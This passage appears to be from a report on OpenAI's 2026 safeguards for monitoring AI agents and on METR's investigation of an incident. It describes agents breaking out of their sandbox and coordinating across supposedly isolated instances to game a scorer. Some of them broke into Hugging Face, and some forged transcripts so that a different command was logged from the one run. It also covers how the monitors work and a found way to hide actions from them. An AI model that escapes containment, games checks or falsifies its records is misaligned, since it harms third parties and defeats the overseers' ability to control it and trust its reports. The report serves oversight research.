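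OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the work and may let the session continue if the alarm was false. False alarms are therefore less disruptive than they would be if each one ended the run. The first version interrupted sessions often, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to do so less.

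To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low-severity, but it gives no rates. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop. It did no harm only because it timed out before it ran. OpenAI also notes that the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour in the replays, which makes the results harder to interpret.

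### Deciding when to wake someone up

By August, OpenAI had set time limits for acting on a flag. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the responsible teams should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

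Pausing by default is only practical if few alarms are false. At the 14% precision in the earlier example, a team would face six false alarms for every real one. OpenAI reduces false alarms by running several checks in sequence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as the company presented it in October 2026. Probes first screen the network's internal activity, and they are set to accept many false alarms so that they miss little. A language model then reads the flagged agents' recent reasoning and actions. If it also finds something suspicious, an investigating model reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. In sensitive cases, a further step compares the transcript with network logs before the system alerts a person.

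The language model reviews reinforcement learning runs on the most advanced models directly, without the probes. For other activity, it also receives a random 5% of what the probes did not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that OpenAI is still finding out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the earlier example, such a sample would contain about 4,700 trajectories, including about nine of the 176 missed hacks. But the language model reads the sample first, so any hack it also fails to recognise will still go unnoticed.

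The best evidence for the system is a real incident from September 2026, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models.

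OpenAI also replayed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI designed the system after the incident and ran the test itself.

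The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

### Keeping reasoning away from the grader

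In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they advise developers to adjust graders so that they penalise exploiting the environment, but to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. A model then gains no reward directly by leaving its plans out of its reasoning, and a monitor can keep reading them.

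OpenAI calls a model more monitorable if its reasoning shows that it intends to cheat, and says it now measures monitorability during training and before deployment. This matters because the reasoning may become less informative even if it is hidden from the grader. The same network writes the reasoning and chooses the actions, so penalizing the actions could also change how the model reasons.

The rule is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a lapse at OpenAI, where graders read the reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI found no evidence that this had made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood mostly agrees with its analysis. A team that follows such a rule should check what text its graders receive.

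### Reading the records after Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what people can learn from trajectories after a serious failure. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying the break-in. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

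The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test, ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because the weakness they had to use could not be exploited. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and began looking for a general method of fooling the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. From the messages and reasoning, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR could not have learned this motive from the outcome alone. The motive also suggests auditing the tasks before the test begins, which might have caught the impossible ones.

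Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the secret strings. They did not simply submit the strings, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had no such check, but the belief led the agents to study how to edit or delete their own records. They found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

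This limits what any monitor can conclude from a transcript alone. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts so that nobody can change them later. That would stop an agent from deleting its history but wouldn't prevent this trick, because the false command is in the record from the start. To expose it, a monitor needs a separate record that the agent can't write to, such as network logs from outside the sandbox.

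Like any team with too many flags, the investigators also had too few readers. The transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data, and the period they examined ended on July 13.

They first arrived at OpenAI on July 29, more than two weeks after the attack. The same evidence existed while the agents were planning the attack, but Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on the evaluation where it began.
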